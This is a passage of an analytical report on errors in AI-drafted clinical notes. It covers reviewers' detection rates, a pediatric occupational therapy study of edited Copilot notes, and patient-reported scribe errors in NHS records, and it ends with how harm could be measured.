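The experiment used messages in an online patient portal, not medical notes, and the physicians had no source document to check against. A clinician signing a visit note at least has a fresh memory of the conversation. Fox and colleagues list higher detection rates from other tasks. In one study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In another, 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from radiology reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. That task was easier because the remaining text showed where words were missing.

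Suppose that 53 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, as in the Davis pilot, and that each has only one. Reviewers who caught a third of these errors would leave about 35 in signed notes, and reviewers who caught half would leave about 26. These detection rates are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the rate for clinicians signing their own notes. The figure of 53 may be too low, since it includes only errors that physicians noticed when prompted by a survey to look for them.

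### Edited Copilot notes in occupational therapy

The study closest to a clinician using a chatbot by hand is *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues, 2026), which took place at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation center in Ontario. The researchers wanted to turn therapists' rough notes into SOAP notes. They didn't use recordings because many sessions took place in classrooms and much of what a therapist observes in a young child never comes up in conversation.

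Ten therapists used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot based on GPT-4, for three weeks. After a week's break, they spent three weeks with a smaller model that the team had trained on the center's own notes. The therapists had to review and edit every draft. Four clinicians then scored 64 notes of each kind, in random order and without labels, on five criteria worth up to 3 points each.

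| Criterion | Therapist alone | Copilot, edited | Custom model, unedited | Custom model, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.24 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Complete | 1.94 | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Concise | 2.57 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 2.57 |
| Relevant | 2.61 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| Organized | 2.06 | 2.51 | 2.33 | 2.49 |

The edited Copilot notes scored higher than the therapists' unaided notes on everything except concision, with the biggest gain in completeness. This is rare evidence about notes after editing, but the scores reflect only how good the notes appeared to raters, who had a scoring guide but no record of the session. They don't measure how many errors the notes contained, and a note with a detailed but invented observation could have scored well for completeness.

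The ratings were also unreliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.16 to 0.41 for a single rater. The notes described different sessions, and the unaided notes varied more in style, so raters may sometimes have guessed which notes were unaided.

The team didn't score Copilot's drafts before editing, so we can't tell how much the therapists improved them. For the custom model, editing raised the scores by only 0.02 to 0.16 points. The ROUGE-1 score between the draft and the edited note was 0.71, which means roughly three words in ten had no match in the other version, although DiMaio and colleagues cite this score as evidence that the editing was light. Some of the therapists' changes may have corrected facts that the raters couldn't check, which would help explain why the scores barely moved.

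Most therapists typed long rough notes that already resembled a finished note, which improved quality but didn't save time. After coaching, six therapists wrote shorter notes and reported finishing faster, but they tended to return to detailed ones. Because the chatbot receives only what the therapist types about the session, the finished note can omit something important even if the chatbot includes everything it was given.

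### Errors that patients found

Some errors are found only after the clinician has approved the text. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after patients told local branches about errors in their records. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (Healthwatch England, July 2026) drew partly on 44 stories from people who chose to answer a survey. Several had found errors that a health professional had missed. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and described the experience as "very traumatising".

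The Guardian reported more of the watchdog's cases at the end of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four of them:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient learned of a condition that the test had not found.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
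- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A scribe recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Each of these would look normal to someone reading quickly. Other transcription errors are easier to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A cardiologist would notice either at once. The errors left after review are therefore likely to be more plausible, on average, than those in the drafts, and harder for the next reader to detect.

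The stories can't provide an error rate because people with a complaint were more likely to respond, and nobody knows how many notes the scribes had written for similar patients. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. One patient said a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

Patients probably miss many errors too. Healthwatch also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, in which nearly 90% of those with an appointment in the past year weren't aware of an AI scribe being used, though in many cases there may not have been one. A patient who doesn't know about a scribe has less reason to check the note, and may blame the doctor for any error in it.

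### Has anyone measured harm?

The trial by Lukac and colleagues recorded one adverse event, which was mild. Its physicians used the two scribes in about 15,000 visits. If a scribe's error caused the event, one case in that many visits is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700.

The trial lasted two months, which may be too short for harm from a bad note to appear. If a note omits a penicillin allergy, the omission does no harm until someone prescribes penicillin, perhaps years later at another clinic. Staff would then have to trace the reaction to the note and know that a scribe had drafted it. The distress patients described to Healthwatch is also a harm, but a trial would record it only if the patient saw the note and complained.

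To connect errors in drafts with harm, a hospital would need to keep the recording, the draft and the signed note for the same visits. Reviewers could then count the errors in the draft, those that survived editing and any that the clinician introduced. The hospital would also have to check later prescriptions, tests and admissions for decisions based on those errors. It would need a comparison group of notes written without AI, because clinicians' own notes also contain errors that can harm patients.
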